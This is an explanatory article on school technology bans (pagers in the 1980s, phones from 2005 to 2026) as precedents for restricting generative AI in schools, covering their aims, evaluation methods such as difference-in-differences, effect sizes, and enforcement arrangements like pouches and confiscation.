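# School Technology Bans as Precedents for AI Restrictions: Enforcement and Effects

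## What is a school technology ban, and how are its effects measured?

A school technology ban is a rule that forbids or restricts students' use of a device or program at school. Schools have banned or restricted pagers, mobile phones, calculators and websites, and since 2022 some have done the same for generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, found national phone bans in 24% of countries in June 2023 and in 58% by March 2026, according to Business Today's *Not just distraction* (2026). People who argue about AI in schools often cite phone bans as the nearest precedent, so it matters what those bans were for and how to tell whether they worked.

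### What counts as a ban

School phone bans may apply all day or only during lessons, and many let students carry a phone if it stays in a bag or pocket. The devices covered also vary. KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a guide from the Kansas legislature's research department, lists smart watches and Bluetooth headphones alongside phones. Many US states exempt students with medical needs or special-education plans.

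Published counts of bans depend on what is counted as a ban. For the GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025), UNESCO's monitoring team looked for bans in national laws or policies and, for some federal countries, in state ones. It included Indiana, where school boards decide whether students may use phones at lunch and what happens to a student who breaks the rule. *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein, 2024), a tally kept for the newspaper Education Week, listed at least 40 states and the District of Columbia in October 2026. It leaves out states that require schools to write a phone policy but do not require any restrictions.

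Neither count measures what happens in classrooms. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) warn in their national study of US schools, *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, that stated policies "may differ substantially from their effective implementation".

### Three aims

Rules of this kind have three aims, which people often treat as one. The most familiar is to stop distraction, so that a student who would otherwise watch videos on a phone under the desk follows the lesson instead. But Allcott and colleagues point out that students without phones may chat with their neighbours or find the same videos on a laptop, which is called substitution, and that teachers lose time enforcing a new rule.

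Other bans are meant to protect students from harms such as online bullying, anxiety or the collection of their personal data. After Georgia passed a phone ban for its younger grades, state lawmaker Scott Hilton called it "a mental health bill" and "a public safety bill", according to PBS's *A majority of U.S. states now have laws banning or regulating cellphones*. The GEM Report team noted that Denmark and France banned Google Workspace, a set of office programs, from schools because of privacy concerns.

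The third aim, which has little to do with phones as such, is to stop a tool from doing the student's work. A calculator or chatbot can complete an exercise that a teacher set so that students would learn by doing it. Friedler and Turner Lee (2025), in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, base much of their case on this concern, arguing that students learn to think and write by writing essays and solving problems, whatever the quality of the result. Friedler, who teaches computer science, describes university students who relied on AI coding tools in introductory courses and then, in third-year courses, stared at blank screens, unsure how to begin. This is one teacher's account, but other teachers have similar worries. Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI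 as a shortcut to avoid work.

The right measure of a ban's effects depends on its aim. If the aim is to reduce distraction, the natural evidence is attention in class and, later, test scores. If it is to reduce harm, the evidence is students' wellbeing and their reports of bullying. If it is to stop students from having a tool do their work, researchers need to know what students can do without the tool. Better homework doesn't show this, since the tool may have written it.

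The aim of a restriction also affects its design. In *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*, Prinstein and Evans (2026) advise state legislators to say what a restriction is for before they choose one. In their view, restricting phones during lessons addresses learning, while a bell-to-bell ban, which also covers lunch and the time between lessons, is better suited to social and emotional harms.

### Reasoning from past cases

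AI restrictions are too new to have much of a record, so people estimate their effects from older bans. A set of past cases used this way is called a reference class. In an example from *Outside view*, a guide to the idea on the forum LessWrong, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, on average, but finished one day before it. They would probably have guessed better if they had ignored their plans for the current essay and looked at when they finished the last few.

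Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes a fuller description of the method by Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The forecaster finds a class of similar past initiatives, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case at a suitable point in that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to project management* traces the method to Kahneman's work on decisions under uncertainty. Planners adopted it to correct optimistic estimates of big projects' costs and durations. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about its validity and limits even for such projects. A school ban also has no single outcome as clear as a budget overrun.

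People tend to compare AI restrictions in schools with phone bans because both involve the same institutions, students and teachers, and the teachers have to enforce both. Phone bans are also recent, and researchers have evaluated a fair number of them. Some advice already treats the two technologies together. Prinstein and Evans, for example, recommend that districts block general-purpose AI platforms on school devices along with social media and games. People could already draw the comparison when New York City and Los Angeles restricted AI in their schools in 2026.

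Reasoning from precedent can fail when past cases differ from the new one in a way that matters. A teacher can see a phone and lock it away, but a chatbot may run on a laptop that the school handed out. The aims can also differ, so a phone ban's success in reducing distraction is little evidence of whether an AI ban would get students to do their own writing.

An argument from precedent can also fail because its cases were picked to suit a conclusion. Friedler and Turner Lee use phones to argue for an AI ban, reasoning that people took years to recognise the risks of phones, so this time schools should act at once. Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, uses phones to argue against a ban, and adds abstinence-only sex education as the "closest fit". A writer who favours a ban could have chosen rules against smoking on school grounds. Even when everyone is honest,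 the choice of cases can largely determine the conclusion.

Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023) reproduces an interview in which Kahneman suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare the statistics for more than one reference class. If they roughly agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think further.

### Comparing schools with and without a ban

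A past ban is a useful precedent only if we know what effects it had. Suppose a group of schools bans phones and its average maths score rises from 60 to 66 out of 100. Scores might have risen without the ban, because the test was easier that year or because students were still catching up after the pandemic.

Comparing test scores or other outcomes only after a ban takes effect, between schools with and without one, is also unreliable because schools that choose a ban differ from the rest. Allcott and colleagues studied lockable pouches, fabric cases with a magnetic lock that students carry with their phones inside. The schools that adopted pouches were larger and more often urban than other schools, and already had lower test scores.

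Difference-in-differences is a method that combines the two comparisons. It takes the change over time in schools with a ban and subtracts the change in similar schools without one. The figures here are invented:

| Average maths score | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with a ban | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Similar schools without a ban | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Difference | −10 | −8 | +2 |

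The schools without a ban gained four points over the same period. If the schools with a ban would also have gained four without it, the ban accounts for the remaining two. On that assumption, the before-and-after figure of six points was three times too large. Comparing the two groups in the second year alone would have suggested that the ban lowered results by eight points. The ten-point gap at the start does not by itself bias the estimate, because the subtraction removes it.

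That calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the ban, the average scores of both groups would have changed by the same amount. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that this can't be tested directly, because nobody observes how the schools with a ban would have done without one. Researchers instead check earlier years. If the two groups' scores rose and fell together for several years before the ban, the assumption is more plausible. However, *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) stresses that parallel trends in earlier years are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. For example, scores could move together for five years and diverge in the sixth because the schools with the ban also hired maths tutors that year.

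The schools' reason for adopting the ban can bias the estimate. The 60 in the table could have come from an unusually bad year that worried principals into adopting the ban. If these schools normally score 62, two points of their gain are a return to normal, and the ban had no effect. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out which ways of selecting into a policy are compatible with parallel trends, and how to gauge the bias when the assumption fails.

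The estimate can also depend on whether change is measured in points or percentages. Four points is a rise of 5.7% for schools that started at 70. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage without a ban, the schools that started at 60 would have reached about 63.4, and the ban's estimated effect would be 2.6 points instead of 2. Trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out, and in most applications the estimate changes with the choice of scale.

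*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the methods, recommends comparing schools with similar characteristics where that makes parallel trends more plausible, plotting the years before and after adoption, and reporting how far the conclusion would hold if the trends were not quite parallel. Schools also rarely all adopt bans in the same year. Older versions of the method can then compare a school starting its ban now with one that started two years ago, whose scores may still be changing because of its own ban. Allcott and colleagues avoid this by comparing each year's adopters with schools that did not adopt pouches during the years studied.

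The comparison schools usually have some phone rule too, so a study estimates the effect of a strict rule compared with a milder one. The difference in actual phone use between the two groups is called the treatment contrast. When it is small, even a very good study may find little effect.

### Reading the size of an effect

Tests use different scales, so a two-point gain may be large in one state and small in another. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the average. If the SD of students' scores in the invented example is 20 points, the two-point effect is 0.1 SD.

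Percentiles are easier to picture than SDs. A student at the 50th percentile scores higher than half of all students. Von Hippel's *Multiply by 37 (or Divide by 0.023)* suggests multiplying an effect in SD by 37 to get percentile points. (The divisor in the title should be 0.027.) An effect of 0.01 SD is therefore about 0.4 of a percentile point, which would move a student in the middle of a ranking of 1,000 past about four others. The invented effect of 0.1 SD would lift that student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The rule works well for the middle three-fifths of students. Near the top and bottom, the same gain in SD moves a student fewer places because there are fewer students close by to overtake.

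Small effects are common in education. By von Hippel's benchmarks, the least effective third of interventions raise scores by 0 to 2 percentile points and the most effective third by more than 7. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of the effects on achievement in randomised trials were below 0.05 SD, or a little under 2 percentile points. Kraft also cautions against dismissing small gains. A cheap rule that reaches every student might be worth having even if its effect would be disappointing for an expensive tutoring programme.

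Some studies of bans have only each school's average score, which makes effects look larger than they are for students. School averages lie closer together than individual scores because stronger and weaker students largely offset each other within each school's average. Mulolli et al. found in data from four US states that scores, with few exceptions, vary more between teachers within the same school than between schools. The SD of school averages is therefore smaller than the SD of students' scores, so dividing the same gain in points by it gives a larger effect.

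Ahn, Myers and Jin (2011) describe how to correct for this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that lies between schools. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), so the SD of school averages is roughly the student SD times the square root of that share. For test scores, Allcott and colleagues assume a share of 0.2, whose square root is about 0.45. An SD of 20 points among students then becomes about 9 points among school averages, and the invented two-point effect, which was 0.1 SD for students, becomes 0.22 SD, about twice as large. For surveys and measures of behaviour they assume 0.1, whose square root is about 0.32, so effects on school averages look about three times as large. Researchers conventionally use these shares when they lack data on individual students, and the accuracy of the converted figures depends on how close the assumed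 shares are to the true ones.

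## Why were earlier bans on pagers and phones dropped, and why did they return?

American schools banned pagers and later allowed them again. A pager, or beeper, is a small receiver that alerts its owner to a message, usually a number to call. In the late 1980s, school officials associated pagers with drug dealers, who reportedly used them to tell students where to pick up and deliver drugs.

### Pagers, 1987 to 2004

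Stratford High School in Nashville had an early ban on beepers. In December 1987 its principal said the school had confiscated five that year and made parents come in to collect them (Associated Press, *Drug Concerns Prompt Student Beeper Ban*). Michigan passed a statewide ban in 1988, and by March 1989 dozens of school districts had bans too (Education Week, 1989).

Penalties for carrying a pager varied widely. New York City's schools only confiscated the pager, according to Associated Press' *Student Beepers Banned*. Philadelphia's school board voted 8–0 to let schools suspend or expel students for carrying one, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988). Tennessee lawmakers considered a bill that would let officials assume that a student with a pager was dealing drugs, search the student's locker and have the police hold the student for up to 24 hours. In New Jersey, a minor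 with a pager risked six months in jail, according to *The Forgotten War on Beepers*, from Pessimists Archive's newsletter about past alarms over new technology.

Maryland made it a crime in 1989 to possess a pager on school grounds. Lawmakers wrote in the law's preamble, printed in Maryland General Assembly's *Education* (1989), that pagers contributed "significantly to the drug trafficking problem" in schools. Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1989* (1989) required a school that caught someone with a pager to call the police at once, and required the officer to arrest the offender and take the device. The maximum penalty was a $2,500 fine and six months in jail.

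Maryland and Michigan also ended up banning phones. Maryland's lawmakers had defined a pager as any device carried to send or receive messages, so a student with a mobile phone was also breaking the law. Michigan's legislature added "other personal communication devices" to its ban in 1995.

By then pagers and phones were becoming ordinary possessions. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Juvenile Law* (2003), a staff note on the last repeal bill, says the law changed because people no longer saw the devices as something only drug dealers used. The legislature lifted the ban in 16 of the state's 24 school systems in 2001, one more in 2002 and the last seven in 2003. In the final repeal, the Maryland General Assembly (2003) added that it did not mean to encourage students to use phones during school hours.

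The argument in Michigan was more about parents. Michigan Legislature's *School Policy* (2003), a Senate staff analysis, reports that students trapped in Columbine High School during the 1999 shooting used phones to reach police and parents, and that families in New York and Washington also used phones on September 11, 2001. Supporters of repeal also said that schools enforced the ban only sporadically, because many teachers were reluctant to punish a student whose phone was switched off in a bag. Opponents replied that drug dealers still worked in and near schools. Some witnesses said students could use handheld computers to send test questions to friends who had the same class later in the day, a newer problem that Michigan Legislature's *Lift State Ban on Cell Phones, Pagers, Etc. in Schools* (2003) also records. The House voted 107 to 0 for repeal, according to MichiganVotes' *2003 House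 Bill 4218 / Public Act 132* (2003), and from the autumn of 2004 each district could set its own rule.

Michigan probably dropped its ban mainly because parents wanted to be able to reach their children, and secondarily because enforcement was weak. Neither state visibly relied on evidence about learning. Supporters of repeal in Michigan said the ban had done little to deter drug use, but the analysts cited no study of this.

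The two laws lasted about 14 and 16 years, but how long a law lasts doesn't reliably show how long schools took it seriously. New Jersey's law was still in force in 2023, according to HumanProgress, six years after its sponsor tried to repeal it.

### New York City's phone ban, 2005 to 2015

New York City's phone ban grew out of its pager rule. In September 2005, under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, the education department added cell phones by name to the list of items students could not bring to school without permission. Carrying one was an offence at the lowest of five levels. The fullest account of what followed is *Price v New York City Bd. of Educ* (Mazzarelli, 2008), the appeals court's opinion in a case parents brought against the rule.

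For months the department did nothing to enforce the rule. In April 2006 it began scanning students at some middle and high schools with mobile metal detectors, looking for guns and knives. Staff found a few weapons and thousands of phones, and confiscated the phones. By July, 3,185 people had signed a petition from a parents' group to stop the confiscations. The teachers' union wanted schools to let students carry phones but not use them.

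Eight parents and a citywide council of parent leaders sued that month. They conceded that schools could ban the use of phones, but disputed the ban on possessing them. In their affidavits they described children travelling long distances by public transport and walking through dangerous neighbourhoods in the dark. The department replied that students had used phones to call friends to fights, cheat in exams and make prank calls to the emergency number. It also said that schools had reported 2,168 incidents involving phones in 2005–06, or about one for every 460 students in a system of about a million. That count shows that phones caused some trouble, but not whether banning them from school buildings reduced it.

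The city won in the trial court. Stone (2007), in *Price v New York City Bd. of Educ*, accepted the city's argument that a ban on use would require teachers to watch for phones, confront students and decide on punishments, whereas security staff could enforce a ban on possession at the door. The parents had proposed lockers, or a desk where students would hand in their phones each morning. Stone found that the city had reason to reject both, given the cost of installing lockers in more than 1,400 schools and the cost of staffing the desks and being liable for lost phones.

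The parents had also asked for any empirical evidence the department had that phones threatened order badly enough to justify a total ban. Stone refused the request because the rule needed only a rational basis. The appeals court upheld the result in April 2008, holding that this policy choice belonged to the schools chancellor, not judges. The ban therefore survived its main legal test without the department having to show that it improved learning or discipline.

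The department also kept the ban after the City Council voted to let students carry phones to and from school and overrode the mayor's veto. In January 2008 News 12 Long Island called the ban "largely symbolic" and reported that many students planned to set their phones to vibrate and keep them out of sight. The department had promised coin-operated lockers outside schools, but they were behind schedule.

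Stone's reasoning depended on security staff at the door, but most schools had no metal detectors. Principals at those schools often ignored the ban, as WNYC's *De Blasio Lifts Cell Phone Ban; Lets Schools Set New Tech Policies* reported, and students kept their phones in their backpacks. Schools enforced the ban mainly in the 88 buildings with detectors, largely in low-income neighbourhoods. Students there left their phones at a corner shop or in a van parked outside, usually for $1 a day. "We're wasting money every day", a student at one of these schools said in KSL's *NYC plans to lift ban on student cellphones in schools*. The New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio and Chancellor Fariña to Lift School Cell Phone Ban* (2015) put the average cost to a family at $180 a year. In the same announcement, the director of the New York Civil Liberties Union said that confrontations over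 phones too often ended in a suspension, a ticket or even an arrest.

Bill de Blasio, who had promised during his 2013 campaign to end the ban, announced the change in January 2015, and it took effect that March. In the New York City Mayor's Office transcript of the announcement, he began with the benefit to parents, describing how he and his wife had relied on a phone to keep track of their daughter when she was in middle school. He then argued that the old policy was unfair, comparing it to "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the US military's former rule on gay service members, because a student's treatment depended on whether anyone checked. Neither he nor the schools chancellor, Carmen Fariña, cited any research on test scores, but Fariña argued that phones could help with teaching, for example by letting students in one class read about the same topic at different levels.

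The unfairness came partly from how the city enforced the rule. Applying the ban strictly everywhere would have meant detectors or searches in hundreds more schools and angered many more parents. Relaxing the rule was cheaper and more popular. The ban lasted almost nine years from the first confiscations, compared with a few months for the city's block on ChatGPT in 2023.

"Lifting the ban" also overstates what changed inside classrooms. Under the new regulation, principals chose a policy together with parents and teachers. Schools that didn't write one promptly got a default policy, which let students bring phones into the building but required them to keep the phones out of sight all day. This is called a no-show rule when students keep phones in their own bags or pockets, and today it would count as a bell-to-bell ban. The city gave up only the ban on possession. WNYC's *Life After the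 Ban* (2015) reports that even this made little difference at most high schools, because staff had already been tolerating phones.

### How many schools prohibited phones?

New York was part of a wider change. In the School Survey on Crime and Safety, a US Department of Education survey of a national sample of public school principals, about 91% of schools prohibited phones in 2009–10. The share fell to about 66% in 2015–16, then rose to about 77% in 2019–20, before most of the current state laws.

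These figures are based on principals' reports of rules against using phones, not against having them. A school could report a ban even if students routinely ignored it. Earlier surveys asked about any phone use during school hours, while the 2019–20 survey asked about non-academic use. A school that let students look things up on their phones in science lessons but banned them otherwise might have answered no to the earlier question and yes to the later one. The change in wording may therefore explain some of the apparent recovery, but not the earlier fall.

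By contrast, Prinstein and Evans write that as late as 2018, phone restrictions in US schools were "largely a matter of individual teacher discretion". Both descriptions could be accurate if most schools had a rule but let teachers decide whether to enforce it.

### The return

France was the first of the larger countries to act. It had banned phones during lessons in 2010, and in August 2018 it extended the ban to the whole school day in primary and lower secondary schools, which students leave at about 15. Upper secondary schools could decide for themselves. Emmanuel Macron had promised the measure in his 2017 presidential campaign.

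In the United States, the current wave of bans began in Florida in 2023. The state's law is an instructional-time ban, which covers only lessons, and teachers may still allow phones for schoolwork. It also requires districts to block social media on their networks and schools to teach students in grades 6 to 12 about social media's effects. Michigan and Maryland had kept phones out of schools statewide two decades earlier, so Florida was first only among the recent laws, although *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) calls it the first state with a statewide phone policy.

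Lawmakers now had different reasons for a ban. Florida lawmakers cited trends in mental health and cyberbullying, and research linking both to smartphones and social media. Phones had also changed. In 2005, students mostly used them for calls and texts. Figlio and Özek report that the share of 13- to 18-year-olds with a smartphone rose from 67% in 2015 to 88% in 2021. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem in their classrooms.

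Other states followed quickly. By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had a law or policy on student phones, and 22 of these dated from that year, according to Prinstein and Evans. ALEC, an association of state legislators, counted at least 40 states by February 2026, matching Education Week's October tally. ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026), published in November, cites another tracker with a count above 40 and adds that many of these laws leave schools to design their own rules.

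Evidence on learning can't have driven most of the new bans, because little existed. When Figlio and Özek reported Florida's results in 2025, the only earlier causal studies they knew of came from England, Norway and Sweden, and all examined bans that individual schools had chosen. The national study by Allcott and colleagues came out in May 2026, and a second large study, led by Harvard researchers, followed in November, by which time at least 40 states had acted. Legislators did have surveys, correlations and teachers' complaints, which were reasonable grounds for concern about phones but not evidence that a ban would help.

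Parents still wanted to reach their children, and the new rules allow for that more than the earlier bans did. Most let students bring a phone to school so that they have it for the journey home. In the large Florida district that Figlio and Özek studied, students must keep phones in their bags all day, but they can contact their parents from the school office and may take their phones out in a schoolwide emergency. New York State has required bell-to-bell restrictions since September 2025. Its law also requires schools to give parents a way to reach their children during the day and bars schools from suspending a student just for using a phone. These two provisions address complaints that helped end New York City's ban.

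Michigan has restricted phones in schools again, but less strictly than under its 1988 law, which stopped students from carrying the devices at all. In February 2026 the governor signed a ban on phones during lessons, starting in the 2026–27 school year, according to Miller Canfield's *Michigan Enacts Statewide Classroom Cell Phone Ban for K–12 Public Schools*. Districts may set stricter rules or allow phones at lunch.

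The international spread has also sped up. The GEM Report team counted 60 education systems with national bans at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later. UNESCO's latest count, from March 2026, was 114, or 58% of countries, according to Business Today, an increase of 35 in about fifteen months. More bans have followed. Sweden, long known for embracing classroom technology, planned one for the autumn, according to Associated Press' *Sweden set to ban mobile phones in schools* (2026). Myanmar's education ministry banned phones during school hours in July, citing excessive use and harmful social media, according to Xinhua's *Myanmar's education ministry bans mobile phone use during school hours* (2026).

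Surveys of schools give a lower figure, at least for richer countries. In the 2025 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, 49.5% of students across OECD member countries attended schools that did not allow phones, compared with 90.1% in the United Arab Emirates, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *خبراء وأكاديميون* ("Experts and academics"), an article in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. The two measures cover different countries, and a national ban may not apply to every 15-year-old. France's 2018 law, for example, put the country on UNESCO's list but let upper secondary schools, where most French 15-year-olds study, set their own rules.

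## How do schools enforce a phone ban?

Phone laws often leave practical decisions to schools, such as when the rule applies, where students keep their phones, who checks, what happens to a student who breaks the rule, and who is exempt. Schools in the same state can make very different choices, and ABC News describes the result across the United States as a "patchwork of rules and enforcement".

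### When the rule applies

In February 2026, Allcott and colleagues worked with the polling company Gallup to ask US students aged 12 to 18 about their schools' phone rules. Among those in public middle and high schools, 39% reported a bell-to-bell ban, 48% said they could use their phones outside lessons, for example at lunch, and 13% reported no formal restrictions.

Other surveys find more bell-to-bell bans. In *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*, Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) found that 56% of teenagers reported one, in a national sample that included private schools. Two thirds of principals told the research organisation RAND that their school had one, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch*. Differences in the samples and questions may explain much of the gap. But principals also tend to report the official rule, while a student whose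 teachers ignore phones at lunch may not consider the school's ban bell-to-bell.

The large Florida district that Figlio and Özek studied extended the state's ban on phone use during instructional time to the whole school day. It wanted to keep lunch and the time between classes free of distraction, stop students from filming each other without permission, and limit inappropriate use of social media.

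Filming also persuaded Charles Longshore, then assistant principal of Dothan Preparatory Academy, a middle school in Alabama, to support a whole-day ban. He told Chalkbeat that he heard two girls were planning to fight in the courtyard between classes and called them into the office about ten minutes beforehand. Hundreds of students ran to the courtyard anyway, phones out, because they had seen the fight advertised in texts and chats. An instructional-time ban wouldn't have applied between classes. The school banned phones for the whole day, two years before Alabama adopted a statewide ban.

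### Where students keep their phones

Schools use six main arrangements, which require different work from staff:

| Arrangement | Where the phone is | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No-show rule | In the student's bag or pocket | Watch for phones in every classroom and corridor |
| Classroom holder | In a caddy or box in the classroom | Make sure students put phones in at the start of each lesson |
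| Locker | In the student's own locker | Make sure students leave phones there between classes |
| Central collection | With staff, in a box or cabinet | Collect and return every phone, every day |
| Lockable pouch | With the student, locked in the pouch | Check pouches in the morning and unlock them in the afternoon |
| Not on campus | At home | Check bags at the door, or rely on students to comply |

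No-show rules are the most common. In the Gallup survey, 49% of students described one, while 16% had to use lockers. Only 8% had lockable pouches, the arrangement that Allcott and colleagues studied nationally. Stricter storage seems to help. The Harvard-led *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) found from staff reports that pouches, central storage and campus bans reduced phone misuse more than other rules did.

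Classroom phone holders suit a ban that covers only lessons, because students can pick up their phones on the way out. Florida's law requires teachers to designate an area for phones during lessons. Robert Docter, who teaches government at Van Nuys High School in Los Angeles, uses a clear plastic caddy on the classroom wall. He said it cost $10 and works fine in *A blow to the phone-free classroom*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of a New York Times article.

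Some schools collect students' phones for the whole day. Dothan's students left theirs in a lockbox, and staff at Glenmount Elementary/Middle School in Baltimore collect phones each morning and put them in a phone locker. This keeps phones out of students' reach but makes the school responsible for hundreds of expensive devices.

Pouches avoid that problem because students carry their own phones. CBS News' *Schools across U.S. turn to a locked magnetic pouch* reports that Yonkers Middle High School in New York State gave more than 1,400 students a pouch each for the year. The students lock and unlock their pouches with magnets at the school entrance and outside the main office. The first day went fairly smoothly at Yonkers, but students at other schools have reported long queues.

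### Who checks

Under a no-show rule, the classroom teacher does most of the enforcing. The teacher must notice a phone under a desk, decide whether to interrupt the lesson, and deal with a student who says they were only checking the time. New York City made much the same argument in court in 2006 to defend its ban on bringing phones into school at all.

Teachers complain that they are each left to enforce a school-wide rule on their own. As Portland, Oregon, prepared to restrict phones for the whole day, Government Technology reported that many schools there had an "off and away" rule for lessons but left enforcement to individual teachers. A teacher who enforces such a rule strictly has more arguments with students than a colleague who doesn't, and students quickly learn which teachers enforce it.

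Pouches move most of the checking to the school entrance, leaving teachers with much less to watch for in class. Allcott and colleagues surveyed teachers at schools that had adopted pouches and found that about 62% of the schools had previously used a no-show rule, while another 23% had no formal phone policy. Among the teachers, 26% said they had been satisfied with the old policy, and 75% were satisfied with the new one. Satisfaction also rose at schools without pouches, by 24 percentage points on average, even though that average includes schools whose rules had not changed. Some of the improvement at pouch schools may therefore come from having a clearer rule of any kind. The teachers were also recalling their earlier opinions, and the new policy may have affected how they remembered them.

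Staff still have to check the pouches. At Van Nuys, students put flat rocks in theirs in place of phones, and staff couldn't tell the difference from outside. A school can also go back to just requiring students to keep phones out of sight, without deciding to. Elijah Bayron, a student in Ithaca, New York, told the New York Times that his school handed out pouches at the start of the year and that they seemed to have disappeared by late November. Teachers now ask students to keep their phones in backpacks or lockers.

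Enforcement often weakens during the school year. When Silver and colleagues surveyed teenagers in May 2026, 44% said their teachers had become less strict about phones since the autumn. Only 13% of the adults living with them said the same, but the teenagers' answers are probably more reliable because they were in the classroom. Silver and colleagues suggest that teachers concentrate on routines in the first weeks and later focus more on covering the material.

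In England, the government expects all school staff to enforce the rule and tells them not to use their own phones for personal reasons in front of pupils. Schools there have also had trouble enforcing their policies. The Department for Education's *Communicating your policy for prohibiting the use of mobile phones in schools* reports that 90% of secondary schools already had policies limiting phones, yet 58% of secondary pupils in a 2024–25 survey said that pupils used phones without permission in at least some lessons. Since September 2026, the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, has also considered how schools implement their phone policies and whether staff and pupils understand them, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's guide *Mobile phones in schools*.

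### What happens when a student breaks the rule

The Florida district's no-show rule applied from the first day of the 2023–24 school year, but the district gave students a grace period of about a month, until September 4, before disciplining them for breaking it. After that, staff could confiscate a phone until the end of the day, and the school could also punish the student, including by suspension. Suspensions rose in the first year. England's Department for Education similarly advises schools to hold trial days and weeks before they enforce a new policy.

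Dothan relied on parents instead. After a first offence, the school kept the phone until a parent came to collect it. Many parents at this high-poverty school worked several jobs, so a student could go for days without a phone. Longshore said the parent usually made sure the child didn't bring it to school again. He did not suspend students for breaking the phone rule, because many were already missing too much school.

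Longshore's approach avoided lost lessons, but it was harsher than Florida's in some ways. A Florida student got a confiscated phone back for the journey home, while a Dothan student might not, and a parent had to find time to visit the school. Longshore's account has no comparison school, so it is better evidence that a school can run a ban without suspensions than that this penalty works best. New York State's law also rules out suspensions for breaking a phone ban.

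### The legal power to confiscate

Figlio and Özek describe confiscation until the end of the day and possible suspension as part of a Florida district's own rule, not the state law. Students in another Florida district could therefore face different penalties under the same state ban.

English schools have an explicit power to confiscate phones. The Department for Education's *Mobile phones in schools* says staff may take a phone as a punishment when a pupil has clearly broken the policy, for instance if they hear it ringing in the pupil's bag. Head teachers may keep it for as long as they consider proportionate, taking into account the pupil's age and any special educational needs or disability. Staff who acted lawfully are not legally liable for losing or damaging a confiscated phone.

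Heads and the staff they authorise may also search a pupil or the pupil's belongings if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the pupil has an item banned by law or listed in the school rules as one staff may search for. The department advises schools to put phones on that list.

These powers rest on legislation, but the guidance that explains them was only advice in its February 2026 version. Since June 29, section 36 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* has required head teachers, or the proprietors of academies and private schools, to "have regard to" it. In English law that generally means following guidance unless there is a good reason not to, so the duty is firmer than advice but weaker than a statutory ban. Browne Jacobson saw no substantive change in the guidance itself. Section 36 does not cover devices that a school provides for its pupils, such as laptops.

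The guidance lets head teachers choose how to store phones, and gives lockers and handing phones to staff as examples. Browne Jacobson advises that schools do not have to install lockers, which would probably be expensive. One secondary school in the guidance tries to prevent disputes by making sure that families accept all its policies before their children arrive from primary school.

### Who is exempt

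Medical need is the most common reason for an exemption. The Florida district lets students use a phone to monitor a health condition if they have given the school medical records. The English guidance says that a school could not reasonably stop pupils with diabetes from using their phones if their glucose sensors send readings to them.

In England, the Equality Act 2010 also requires schools to make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils, and a school that refuses necessary access to a phone may be breaking the law. Contact, a charity for families with disabled children, drew attention to this duty in its notice *Schools phone guidance highlights reasonable adjustment duties* (2026) when the guidance became statutory. A school can limit an exemption to one purpose at an agreed time and place, such as the office of the teacher in charge of the year group. Under the guidance, schools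 should also be flexible with pupils who need a phone because of their home circumstances, such as young carers.

Schools that use locked pouches need a way to give some students quicker access to their phones. Region 13 ESC's *Yondr Product Pricing*, a Texas education service centre's price list for the largest pouch supplier, includes eight free Velcro pouches for a school of 500, for students with medical or other needs. Under a pouch contract proposed in Philadelphia, students whose special-education plans allow phone use would not need a locked pouch, according to WHYY's *Philly school district could spend $5 million*.

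Emergencies are harder to plan for, because parents and schools may disagree about what counts as one. The Florida district lets students take out their phones in a schoolwide emergency, but under a pouch system they would first have to reach an unlocking magnet. English schools tell parents to call the office, which passes on the message. Some families find other ways to communicate. Melinda Long, whose daughter attends a New York high school with pouches, told the New York Times that they message each other during the day in a shared Google document.

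Florida's exception for schoolwork is simple to apply if phones are in backpacks, but much less practical if a whole class has to unlock its pouches first. The English guidance lets schools run schemes in which pupils bring their own laptops or tablets, but these may not include phones. It suggests that schools consider giving sixth-form students, usually aged 16 to 18, limited access to their phones out of sight of younger pupils.

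### Money and staff time

CBS News puts the price of a pouch at roughly $25 to $30 per student, while the New York Times gives $20 to $25. In the Texas price list, pouches for a school of 500 cost $13,500 at a discounted $27 each, and the first year's package includes the magnetic unlocking bases.

District bills are much larger. Cincinnati spent $500,000 on pouches for grades 7 to 12, and Philadelphia considered a $5 million contract. New York State set aside $13.5 million to help districts enforce its ban. Yondr, the main pouch supplier, paid two lobbyists in the state more than $100,000 while legislators considered a ban in 2024. Schools and districts there paid Yondr at least $4 million the following year.

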